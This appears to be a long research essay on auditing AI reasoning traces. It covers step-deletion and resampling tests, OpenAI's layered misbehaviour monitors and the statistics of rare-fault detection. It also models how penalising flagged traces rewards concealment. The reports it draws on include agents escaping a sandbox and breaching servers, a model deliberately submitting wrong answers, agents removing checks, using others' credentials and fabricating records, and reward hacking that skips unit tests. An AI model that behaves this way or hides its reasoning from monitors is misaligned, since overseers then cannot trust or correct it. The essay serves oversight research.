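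Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is theatre, but he also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to the well-known fact. As with any planted error, a later correction hides the step's influence. The unchanged answer therefore shows only that a well-known fact can outweigh one false sentence, which most users would want.

Khanzadeh altered one step per trace, on question answering, and describes no tool calls, so the study is evidence about cost only in the easy case. Testing every step of a 50-step agent run this way, with 100 runs per step, would take 127,500 steps. At five seconds each, running them one after another would take about a week. Parallel runs would shorten this if the tester can copy everything the agent interacts with.

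### Opening the model instead

A tester with access to a model's internals can avoid writing the trace again. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its team is separate from the one behind the True Thinking Score. The method, called circuit-based reasoning verification, needs a lot of preparation.

Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a component that processes each token separately and whose activations are hard to interpret. The team trained a substitute, called a transcoder, for the MLP in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. A transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's output using only a few active features at a time, and researchers can often tell what a feature stands for. With the transcoders in place, the team used an algorithm to build an attribution graph for each step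 by tracing the strongest contributions backward from the output. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens, and its weighted links show how strongly one node contributes to another.

The team computed statistics from each graph, such as the number of active features and the density of the links, and trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct. They got training labels for arithmetic and logic problems by keeping only steps on which a larger model and an automatic check agreed.

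The graphs did contain information about errors. On arithmetic, the classifier ranked a random wrong step above a random correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best competing method. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. That isn't accurate enough for routine use, because catching 95% of the wrong steps on GSM8K would mean also flagging about 80% of the correct ones. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on the word problems, so each new domain probably needs its own labelled steps.

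Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues call their method "too computationally intensive" for a practical verifier and present it as a scientific instrument. They avoided reasoning models because long traces with searching and backtracking could obscure what happens in a single step. Checking a 200-step trace from such a model would require 200 graphs, and each new model would first need its own set of transcoders. The graphs also describe the model with its transcoders installed, which only approximates the original.

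The classifier predicts whether a step is correct, not whether it influenced the answer. The team did run a few causal tests. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied too early. The researchers found that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active at that point, and they set it to zero. The model then added first and reached the right answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature contributed to the error, but a person had to pick the case and interpret the graph.

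The parameter-editing method in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* needs less preparation. For each step, the researchers start from a fresh copy of the model and apply five small training updates that make it less likely to write that step. They then measure how much its confidence in an answer changes. A 200-step trace would need 1,000 updates, and the researchers list this amount of computation as a limitation. They ran the procedure once on 1,000 traces and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which steps would score in the top 40%. Running that predictor on every step takes little compute, but it only estimates a step's influence from its resemblance to steps already tested, without testing the step itself.

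### Deleting steps without writing the trace again

The best reply to the $2,000 figure is that a causal check doesn't require resampling. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called AttriCoT, in which the model is run on existing text and generates nothing new. The method divides the question and the trace into units, such as sentences, then deletes one unit and records the probability the model assigns to every token in the remaining text. A single run over the text, called a forward pass, shows how the deletion affects every later unit, so deleting each unit once covers all pairs of an earlier and a later unit.

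To turn the measurements into scores, they fit a linear equation for each unit t of the output:

average log probability of unit t = γₜ + Σ (importance of earlier unit j for t) × (1 if j is present, 0 if not)

The constant γₜ is the log probability of unit t when nothing precedes it. A large positive importance means the model would have been much less likely to write unit t without unit j.

The test needs one forward pass per unit, so the 200-step trace takes 200 passes plus a few for the question. Each pass reads nearly the whole trace, for a total of about 2 million tokens. The number of passes grows in proportion to the length of the trace, but the number of tokens grows with its square. Reading is cheaper than writing because a transformer can process a given text all at once but has to write one token at a time. If reading costs $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the output price, the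 test costs about $4, and resampling costs 500 times as much.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic. For each unit of output, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, choosing those a method ranked highest, and measured how far the later unit's log probability fell. A better ranking produces a larger fall. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of a masking test by Bogdan and colleagues, which takes about as much computation. Rankings produced by prompting a language model scored much lower. On the logic puzzles, AttriCoT and the masking test scored nearly the same, and for one model the masking test scored slightly higher.

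This evaluation, like AttriCoT itself, deletes text and measures the log probability of the original wording. It shows that AttriCoT predicts the effects of deletions well. Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT with resampling, so their results don't show whether it finds the steps that resampling would find.

One reason to expect differences is that the later steps stay in place after a deletion and, according to the paper on interventional step credit, may still carry the information that the deleted step supplied. In sentence 13 of the example about binary digits, the model decides to convert the number to decimal. If a tester deletes that sentence but leaves the conversion in the trace, the model can still get the right answer from the conversion. AttriCoT may recover part of the connection, because it also scores the influence of sentence 13 on the conversion and of the conversion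 on the answer. But it can't show what the model would have done without that plan.

The linear equation also can't represent two steps that can substitute for each other, because it adds up the effects of separate deletions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the example with two routes, the single corruptions lowered the answer's probability by two points and one point. A linear model would predict a loss of about three points for both together, but the actual loss was 93. The team also tried doubling the number of passes, using the extra ones to delete random pairs of units. This improved the scores only slightly, and the equation still had no term for a joint effect.

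Testers can use AttriCoT without access to a model's weights, but they need the model's log probabilities for text they supply. Many companies don't provide these for their commercial models.

### A test that needs only a chat interface

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, designed a test for that situation. They ask a model to think step by step, then split its visible response into sentences. In a new prompt, they give the model the question and all but one of the sentences, and ask for the answer. If the answer changes, they count the missing sentence as necessary. They also present each sentence alone to see whether it is sufficient, and shuffle the sentences three times. Testing a response with n steps takes 2n + 3 calls, or 15 for a typical six-step response.

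They first tested ten large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on up to 500 examples of each of four tasks, for $1 to $2 per model and task. They later extended the study to 16 models and six tasks for less than $150 in total, which is under a tenth of the cost of resampling the 200-step trace once.

Most models rarely changed their answers when a sentence was removed from their reasoning. GPT-5.4 changed its answer 0.1% of the time when judging whether a film review was positive, and 8.8% of the time on mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 1.7% of the time on medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty call the steps of most of the models they tested decorative. Some models depended much more on single steps. MiniMax-M2.5 changed its answer 37% of the time on film reviews, and the reasoning model o4-mini did so 88% of the time on both reviews and mathematics.

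The low rates support a weaker conclusion than that. The question stays in the prompt even when the tester shows the model one step and asks for an answer based only on it. GPT-5.4 recovered its answer from a single sentence 98% of the time on film reviews, but it can presumably classify a short review without any reasoning. The test also uses the visible response, which averaged 3 to 17 steps depending on the model and task. If a model hides its reasoning trace, the visible steps may be a tidy account written after the actual reasoning.

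Basu and Chakraborty ran each prompt once, with the model set to pick the most likely token every time. This avoids repeated runs but also hides changes in probability. If removing a step lowers the chance of an answer from 95% to 60%, the model still gives that answer and the test records no change.

They do address the problem of several routes to one answer, but their argument reverses an inequality. If a model has k independent routes, they argue, removing a step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so a necessity rate of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But if the rate is at most 1/k, a rate of 0.1% means that k is at most 1,000, and two routes are enough to bring the rate down to zero. Their own data include a likely case of redundancy. Written reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics by 94 points, yet removing any one step changed its answer only about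 1% of the time. Redundant steps would produce this pattern, although formatting problems may explain part of the 94-point gap, since a gap that large implies that the model got almost nothing right when it answered directly.

Programming errors can also distort the results of an inexpensive test. In an early version, the program that extracted answers about news topics picked up category names that a model had only mentioned in passing. Correcting this error changed Claude's necessity rate on that task from 73% to 3.5% and its accuracy from 27% to 86%. Some high necessity rates that remain in the study come with similarly low accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, has 76% necessity and 36% accuracy on the same task. These rates may be genuine, but someone should read the raw responses before treating the rates as evidence that a model depends on its reasoning.

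### Which claim of infeasibility survives

A causal check on every step of a trace can be affordable. At the prices assumed here, a deletion test on all 200 steps costs about $4, which is 20 times the cost of the trace. A company would be unlikely to run it on all its traffic, since testing a million traces would add $4 million to a bill of $200,000. But it could easily afford to test thousands of traces, and every trace behind an important enough decision.

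For traces of 200 steps, resampling every step enough times to detect shifts of two to five points costs roughly 160,000 to a million times as much as producing the traces. Lower prices don't change that ratio, and longer traces increase it. Testing every combination of steps is impossible on any budget. When an agent's actions affect the outside world, a tester may be unable to repeat even one step safely.

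There is little evidence on how well the tests that take less compute can stand in for resampling. Basu and Chakraborty compare their measure with other recent ones only in principle. The closest evidence comes from Bogdan and colleagues, who found a weak correlation between their masking test and resampling. So a developer who deletes each step in turn and sees no effect can't conclude that no step influenced the answer.

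At the prices used here, $10,000 pays for deletion tests on 2,500 traces or full resampling of five. An auditor can also resample a few steps in each of many traces, but needs a way to choose which steps to test.

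## Choosing which traces and steps to check

An auditor who can resample only a few hundred steps should first have a monitor read every trace once, which is a cheaper check and covers them all. At $4 per million input tokens, reading a million traces of 10,000 tokens costs about $40,000, a fifth of what the traces cost to produce. (This price is twice the one assumed for deletion tests, because the monitor may be a larger model than the one that produced the traces.) Having the monitor also write a 200-token verdict on each trace adds about $4,000.

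Monitoring a trace while the model is still working costs more than reading it once at the end. A monitor that rereads the whole trace so far at ten evenly spaced points reads 5.5 times as many tokens, which raises the cost to $220,000. That is slightly more than the cost of generating the traces, but about a nine-thousandth of the $2 billion cost of resampling every step.

### How OpenAI reads its models' traces

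OpenAI already does something like this. In July 2026, some of its agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its internal monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response.

The early layers use little computation, and the later ones use more on the cases that remain, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the post. First, activation probes, which are small classifiers, scan the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning trace and tool use. If something looks wrong, an investigating agent can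 read the agent's whole history and run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

In August, SecurityWeek reported that the classifiers inspect internal activity at every token the model samples. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends training runs of its most advanced models, and internal traffic from its coding agent Codex, directly to the reviewer model without using the probes. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space.

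OpenAI replayed the recorded July incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result. In a live case in September, a model in training found a way to reach the internet. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

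This is good evidence that a large developer can read everything its most capable models write during training. It is much weaker evidence of how much the reading catches, because OpenAI gave no detection rates. It is also not blanket verification, because none of the layers described removes a step and lets the model continue without it.

### What reading misses

Reading a trace works best when it contains the evidence. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which anyone can see what the model did by comparing its trace with its submission. The model listed all ten correct answers to a test question in its trace, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong answers.

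Checking a model's written reasoning can miss thoughts the model didn't write down. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with natural language autoencoders, which use one trained module to turn a model's activations into an English description and another to rebuild the activations from that description. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. Its trace never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". Across 16 evaluations, this method measured a rate of test recognition above 5% in ten, while the rate in the written traces stayed near zero in most of them.

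The descriptions also come from a trained model, and they can contain false phrases even when the reconstruction is good. Still, an auditor who read only the traces would have concluded that Claude almost never suspected a test, and would have trusted its good behaviour more than the evidence justified.

Reading a trace also can't establish whether a sentence in it influenced the model's decision. A monitor would rightly flag a survival statement in one of the blackmail traces, though resampling showed that such statements barely affected the decision. The flag is a good reason to look closer, but it would be a mistake for the auditor to report the sentence as the model's motive.

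### How well model judges find bad and missing steps

Language models do most of this reading, so their accuracy as judges matters. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested this accuracy on mathematics solutions to which they had added faults. They started with 450 solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which human annotators had marked every step as correct and useful. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the step before, for example by flipping a comparison or swapping two quantities.

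Mittal and Arike call a step acausal if it doesn't follow logically. Their benchmark doesn't test whether a step influenced the model's answer.

The researchers used three models from 2025 as judges. In the easier task, a judge was given the steps up to and including the altered one and had to determine whether that last step followed. In the harder task, it was given the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step. The researchers repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

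| Judge | Bad step caught | Sound step flagged | Exact step named | Perfect solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | between the other two | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps, but it also rejected nearly three in ten good ones. Running a judge over whole traces also produces many false alarms. As the last column shows, even the best judge reported an error in 40% of solutions that had none. One possible reason is that a judge checking 13 steps has 13 chances to flag a good step by mistake. In a trace with 200 steps, it has many more.

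The judges were poor at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked for a completeness score from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the average score was still around 3. The researchers left the beginning and end intact, so a 13-step solution lost only six steps at this level. A reader who knows the mathematics could fill some of those gaps, so a 3 is sometimes reasonable. But the scores hardly followed the amount of missing work. At the highest deletion level, the best rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.33. GPT-4.1 had produced those reference scores with access to the deleted steps.

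Newer judges may well do better, and looking for sabotage is a different task from looking for a flipped inequality. The weakness on missing steps is more worrying for an auditor, because a trace that leaves out the real source of an answer can look complete. Mittal and Arike recommend using completeness scores only to decide what to examine next, and combining them with step-level audits or agreement among several judges.

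### Why most flags are false when faults are rare

Suppose that 100 of a million traces are bad, and that a monitor catches 90% of the bad traces and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. This monitor would be far better than any judge in C2-Faith, but it would flag 90 bad traces and 9,999 good ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct.

Most of the monitor's flags are wrong because bad traces are rare. If half of the traces were bad, 99% of its flags would be correct. With only 100 bad traces in a million, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half of its flags to be correct.

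Spending ten minutes on each of the 10,089 flags would take one person about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from running round-the-clock alerts on all its traffic. Only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night. Most others are held until working hours, and alerts are off for internal Codex traffic.

A second check on the flagged traces leaves far fewer to review. If it has the same accuracy as the first monitor and makes its errors independently, it will keep 81 of the 90 bad traces and only 100 of the 9,999 good ones. But the errors may not be independent. A trace from a legitimate security task may discuss break-ins at length, and two models reading the same words will probably both flag it. An investigator that looks at something else, such as network logs, is more likely to clear it. The second check also wrongly clears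 nine bad traces, which nobody will look at again unless another part of the programme picks them up.

### What a random sample can show

Random sampling avoids one weakness of a monitor, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a bad trace looks like. Suppose an auditor draws m traces at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)ᵐ, which is close to e^(−rm) when r is small. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5%. Setting e^(−rm) equal to 0.05 gives rm = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so

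highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/m.

By the statistical rule of three, an auditor who checks 3,000 traces and finds no failures can say that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. A million traces could still contain up to 1,000 failures.

The sample is much less useful for finding a particular rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 traces, the chance that 3,000 traces include at least one case is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 26%. The auditor would need about 30,000 traces to raise that chance to 95%.

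These figures hold only if the check detects every failure in the sampled traces and the traces are independent. If it detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/m. Agent traces are often not independent. A flaw in one training environment may affect every trace from that environment and none from the others, so 3,000 traces from 30 environments can be closer to 30 observations than to 3,000. The bound also applies only to the model and the kind of work that the auditor sampled. If developers use the audit results in a reward, even occasional random audits can change what models write, because the models are then trained on the test used to audit them.

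Within those limits, random samples can support claims about fairly common behaviour. For example, an auditor can estimate how often a trace leaves out a hint that changed the answer, or what share of self-checking steps have any influence. Random samples can also reveal whether a monitor is missing a lot. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag to the reviewer model, because it is still working out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

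The 5% sample is more likely to include bad traces the probes missed when there are many of them. If the probes miss 1,000 bad traces, about 50 will reach the reviewer. In the example above, the monitor missed only ten, so a 5% sample has a 40% chance of containing at least one, which the reviewer still has to recognise. If the reviewer finds nothing, that suggests the probes haven't missed a large number of bad traces, but they could easily have missed a few.

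### Searching where a failure would be grave

A limit on how often failures occur doesn't account for how severe they are. An auditor can tolerate a sloppy citation in one trace in 10,000, but not an agent deleting a hospital's records at the same rate. To catch severe failures, the auditor has to choose traces based on the harm the model could have done in them.

An auditor can divide the traces by risk and sample each group separately. Suppose that in 10,000 of the million traces, the agent had access to payments or passwords. An auditor with time for 3,000 traces could take 2,000 at random from this group and 1,000 from the other 990,000. If all 3,000 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15% for the risky group, or 15 traces, and 0.3% for the rest, or nearly 3,000 traces. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have included only about 30 traces from the risky group, and could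 have ruled out only failure rates above 10% there.

If the auditor finds failures, they can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each one. A failure in the risky group counts as five, because the auditor checked one in five traces there, and a failure in the other group counts as 990, because the auditor checked one in 990. This works only if someone recorded how the traces were chosen. Traces picked because they looked suspicious can prove that a failure exists, but they can't be used to estimate the rate.

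OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* argues that some serious failures are too rare to show up in routine use, or need conditions that existing evaluations don't cover. OpenAI therefore gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for them. An auditor agent changes a task or its environment, watches how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. These searches have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that were in their way, and made up replacement records without telling the user. The searches show what a model can be brought to do, but not how often it happens in ordinary work. A developer can then check whether the monitors would have caught the behavior.

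Choosing what to check by risk requires someone to judge the risk beforehand, and that judgement can be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that the July incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where its misbehaviour monitors weren't switched on. In hindsight, tests of hacking ability look like an obvious place for monitors. The incident is a strong argument for reading everything where the budget allows, and for keeping some random checks in areas that everyone considers safe.

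### Picking steps within a trace

After selecting a trace, the auditor has to decide which of its 200 or so steps to resample. Picking five at random gives only a 2.5% chance of including any particular step. Random picks are fine for estimating how many steps matter on average, but they are a poor way to explain one decision.

The monitor's finding often suggests which step to test. OpenAI describes an agent that turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. It had apparently taken the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. An auditor would test the sentence in which the agent applies the instruction to the alerts. If the agent stops disabling them when the auditor resamples to remove that sentence, the misunderstanding probably contributed. If it disables them just as often, and the idea doesn't reappear in different wording, the auditor should look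 for another cause.

Resampling an agent requires a safe way to repeat its actions. OpenAI uses a separate language model to simulate tool responses, based on the recorded calls and a snapshot of the code the agent was working on. The agent can then act differently than it did in the original run and still get responses from its tools. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal to the agent that the environment is artificial.

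If no step stands out, the auditor can search for the point where the answer shifts. For the same 200-step trace, the auditor would restart the model 100 times each from the beginning and from every twentieth step after it, and record the answers. This generates about 5.5 million tokens and costs $110. If the final answer appears in 30% of runs from step 60 and in 85% from step 80, the auditor can repeatedly halve the stretch between them. Five more restart points are enough to isolate a single step and cost at most another $100. The whole search costs about a tenth as much as the full test.

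The shortcut can miss two shifts in opposite directions within the same 20 steps, because they can cancel out. It will also fail to isolate a step if the answer drifts gradually, as it did with the unmentioned professor hint. In that case, the auditor learns from the failure that no single step is responsible.

Auditors can also choose steps by sentence type. Plans, doubts and changes of direction deserve priority over arithmetic, given the resampling results of Bogdan and colleagues. Mittal and Arike cite the same work to argue that steps which advance a solution matter disproportionately, but this overstates the finding, since many correct and useful steps are plain calculations. A judge model can also suggest where a trace goes wrong, but it finds the exact step in 56% to 68% of short solutions, so the auditor should test the neighbouring steps as well.

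### Steps written after the answer has settled

Signals from inside the model could narrow the choice further. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to find when a model settles on its answer. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into next-token probabilities. At the end of each step, they read off the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if it exceeded 30%. They then compared this with whether the trace had already stated the answer.

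Across nine open-weight models and seven sets of reasoning problems, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. The type of problem affected agreement more than the model did. Agreement was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic puzzles, but 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems.

Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping types. The largest, at 58%, is what they call confabulated steps, in which the model keeps writing out reasoning but its internal probability hardly changes. They label 20% hidden reasoning, in which the probability jumps between two steps although the model neither states nor withdraws an answer in the trace.

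On average, steps flagged only as confabulated had no measurable effect on the accuracy of the final answers. When the researchers replaced the text of these steps, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.78). This flag therefore doesn't seem to be a sign that something important is hidden, and an auditor with a limited budget should probably skip these steps and test earlier ones.

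That advice needs some care because a few steps can matter even when the average is near zero, and accuracy stays the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Li and colleagues report that the committed answer never changed during confabulated steps in 314 cases, but this is partly true by definition, since they select these steps for a stable internal signal. Agreement was lower in the settings where written reasoning helped accuracy most, so an early internal answer doesn't mean the model didn't need the trace.

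The null result shouldn't be extended to the hidden-reasoning steps, which are more promising candidates for resampling because the model's leaning changes there. The detector could also flag an open calculation that makes the answer nearly certain one line before the model writes it down, so the "hidden reasoning" label doesn't necessarily indicate concealment. The method also needs the model's weights and the correct answer, and an auditor investigating an agent's decision may have neither.

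### A staged budget

A programme can combine these methods in stages, each passing fewer traces to a more expensive check. The cost estimates use the same illustrative prices as before, with 100 runs for each resampled step. In the middle stage, an agent is assumed to read 100,000 tokens of traces and logs to investigate each flag.

| Check | Traces covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read every trace once | 1,000,000 | $40,000 |
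| Investigate every flagged trace | 10,089 | $4,000 |
| Resample 5 chosen steps per escalated trace | 100 | $5,000 |
| For comparison: resample every step | 1,000,000 | $2 billion |

The first three rows add up to $49,000, about a quarter of the cost of producing the traces. If people reviewed all the flags, it would take 1,680 hours and cost about $100,000 at $60 an hour, so the investigating agent pays for itself even if it settles only a small part of the flags.

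The $5,000 for resampling pays for 100 runs per step, which reliably detect only shifts of about 20 points or more. To detect five-point shifts, an auditor could test one step per trace with 1,570 runs, for about $15,800. Choosing a few steps beforehand also reduces the correction for multiple tests. Detecting a five-point shift takes about 2,330 runs per step when five steps in a trace are tested, compared with 4,060 when all 200 are tested.

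Filling the 100 places takes judgement, but most should go to the traces that look worst after investigation or that had the most at stake. Reserving 20 for traces drawn at random from the whole million would give the auditor something to compare the suspicious traces with. If a stated plan changes the outcome in 15 of the 20 ordinary traces and in almost none of the escalated ones, that difference is worth investigating. The random sample won't help to find the ten bad traces that the monitor missed, because the chance of including even one of them is about 0.02%.

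## What models learn when the check affects their reward

The checks in the staged budget don't change the model. A monitor flags a trace and someone investigates. But a developer who already has a verdict on every trace may want to use the verdicts in training, by giving flagged outputs a lower reward. The monitor then becomes a grader, a model or program whose score enters the reward, and training makes the outputs it flags less likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to work honestly, but it may instead learn to misbehave in ways the trace doesn't show, because that also avoids the penalty.

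### When concealment earns more than honesty

Some simple algebra shows which of the two to expect. Let b be the extra reward that a kind of misbehaviour earns over honest work, for example when an agent tampers with a test it can't pass. A flag costs λ. The grader flags the misbehaviour with probability d if the trace shows it and d₀ if the trace doesn't. Working without showing it costs c, because a model that leaves part of its reasoning unwritten will presumably fail more often. Relative to honest work, which earns 0, the average rewards are

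open misbehaviour: b − λd

concealed misbehaviour: b − c − λd₀

Honest work beats open misbehaviour if λd > b, but it beats concealed misbehaviour only if

λd₀ + c > b.

Suppose b = 1, λ = 2, d = 0.9 and d₀ = 0.1. Open misbehaviour then earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the penalty discourages it. If c is 0.3, concealed misbehaviour earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is more than honest work earns, so training will favour it. If c is 1, concealed misbehaviour earns −0.2 and honest work earns the most. The same grader and penalty can therefore train a model to be honest on tasks where it has to write out its misbehaviour to succeed at it, and to conceal its misbehaviour on tasks where it doesn't.

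Without a penalty, open misbehaviour earns a reward of 1 and concealed misbehaviour, at c = 0.3, earns 0.7, so training on results alone slightly favours traces that show what the model is doing. This may be why monitors find lines like "Let's hack" at all. Concealed misbehaviour earns more than open misbehaviour once λ exceeds 0.375, but open misbehaviour still earns more than honest work until λ reaches about 1.1. A mild penalty can therefore remove the evidence while both kinds of misbehaviour still earn more than honest work.

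With c = 0.3 and no false alarms, a penalty λ above 7 makes honest work more rewarding than concealment. But graders also flag honest work at some rate f, which changes the condition to λ(d₀ − f) + c > b. If f is 0.05, λ has to exceed 14, and at that threshold false alarms reduce the reward for honest work by an average of 0.7. If the grader can't distinguish concealed misbehaviour from honest work, d₀ equals f and no penalty is high enough.

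### What wider coverage adds

Reading more traces raises d but doesn't change d₀. Suppose that tests of the agent's actions flag 10% of misbehaviour regardless of what the trace contains, and that a grader who also reads a trace showing the misbehaviour catches eight in nine cases that the tests miss. The table gives the average reward, relative to honest work, as the grader reads a larger share of the traces.

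| Traces read | d | d₀ | Open misbehaviour | Concealed, c = 0.3 | Concealed, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

When concealing misbehaviour is hard, as at c = 1, open misbehaviour earns the most reward until the grader reads half of the traces. Beyond that, honest work earns the most, as supporters of wide coverage hope. When concealment is easy, it becomes the most rewarding option once the grader reads a quarter of the traces, and reading the rest doesn't reduce its reward.

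Blanket verification might do better than reading because it could in principle raise d₀. If the written steps are only a cover for something else, changing them should leave the outcome unchanged, which a tester could treat as a warning. But many honest traces would trigger the same warning because they contain repeated checks and more than one route to the answer. A grader that penalized steps that don't affect the outcome would raise f along with d₀, and only the difference between them helps.

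### Random audits have the same effect

Checking only a random sample of outputs can still favour concealment. Suppose the whole check, including the tests of actions, runs on a random share p of outputs. Open misbehaviour then earns b − pλd on average and concealed misbehaviour earns b − c − pλd₀, the same as under a full check with a penalty of pλ. Checking one output in ten with a penalty of 20 therefore has the same expected effect as checking every output with a penalty of 2. It costs a tenth as much but favours concealment equally.

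If the penalty stays at 2, a 10% audit rate is too low to change much. Open misbehaviour earns 0.82 and concealed misbehaviour earns 0.68, so the model keeps misbehaving and its traces keep showing it. Above an audit rate of about 19%, concealing the misbehaviour earns more than showing it.

The equivalence holds for average rewards, but DeepSeek's method rescales rewards by the standard deviation of each group. Suppose all 16 outputs in a group cheat and earn one point each, and an audit catches one of them. The caught output has an advantage of −3.9 and the others +0.26 whether the penalty is 2 or 20, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. In such a group, a developer can't make up for rare audits with harsher penalties.

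### Paying for what can be measured

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom study this kind of problem by modeling an employer who pays a worker for several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker's attention is limited, so giving more to one task leaves less for the others. In the most extreme case, the worker finds a measured and an unmeasured task equally demanding. With a fixed wage, the worker has no preference about how to divide attention between them and can follow the employer's wishes. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, makes it worthwhile to move all of that attention there.

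Holmström and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which rewards teaching the tested skills at the expense of curiosity and clear expression. They conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even if the employer has an excellent measure of part of the job. When a model is rewarded for its reasoning trace, the measured part of the job is writing a trace the grader accepts, and the unmeasured part is behaving well where the grader can't see it. Leaving the trace out of the reward is equivalent to paying a fixed wage.

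The analogy with a worker on a bonus contract has limits. The worker reads the contract and chooses how to respond, but a model in training need not know that a grader exists. Training reinforces whatever outputs score well, so a model can learn to conceal misbehaviour without intending to, if by chance some outputs don't mention it and escape the penalty. Training can't reinforce a form of concealment that never appears in the sampled outputs, even if it would score well. A worker's bonus also ends with the contract, while training changes the model itself, so habits learned under one grader may carry over to tasks that have none.

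Because the model learns from samples, the penalty's effect can also change over time. Suppose a task is too hard for the model to do honestly, and training uses DeepSeek's formula with a penalty of 2. In a group of 16 outputs, 10 cheat openly and get flagged, five are honest failures, and one cheats without showing it. Their rewards are −1, 0 and 1 respectively, which gives advantages of about −0.7, +0.9 and +2.6. The five honest attempts together get a larger push than the one concealed cheat, so the model at first becomes more honest. Later, once open cheating has disappeared, a group may contain 14 honest failures and two concealed cheats. The honest attempts now have an advantage of −0.4 and the concealed cheats still have +2.6. Training now favors concealed cheating, but a developer who stopped watching after the first phase would think the penalty had worked.

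### A monitor that stayed outside the reward

The main experiment on this question comes from OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. They first monitored a reasoning model during training without letting the monitor affect its reward. The model, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, was from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. It had to add functions to a codebase until all of the unit tests, small programs that check the code, passed.

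During training, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. The researchers could identify both afterwards by searching the code for the relevant text, so they could compare the monitor's results with those of the search. The monitor was GPT-4o with a simple prompt, and it was much less capable at programming than the model it monitored.

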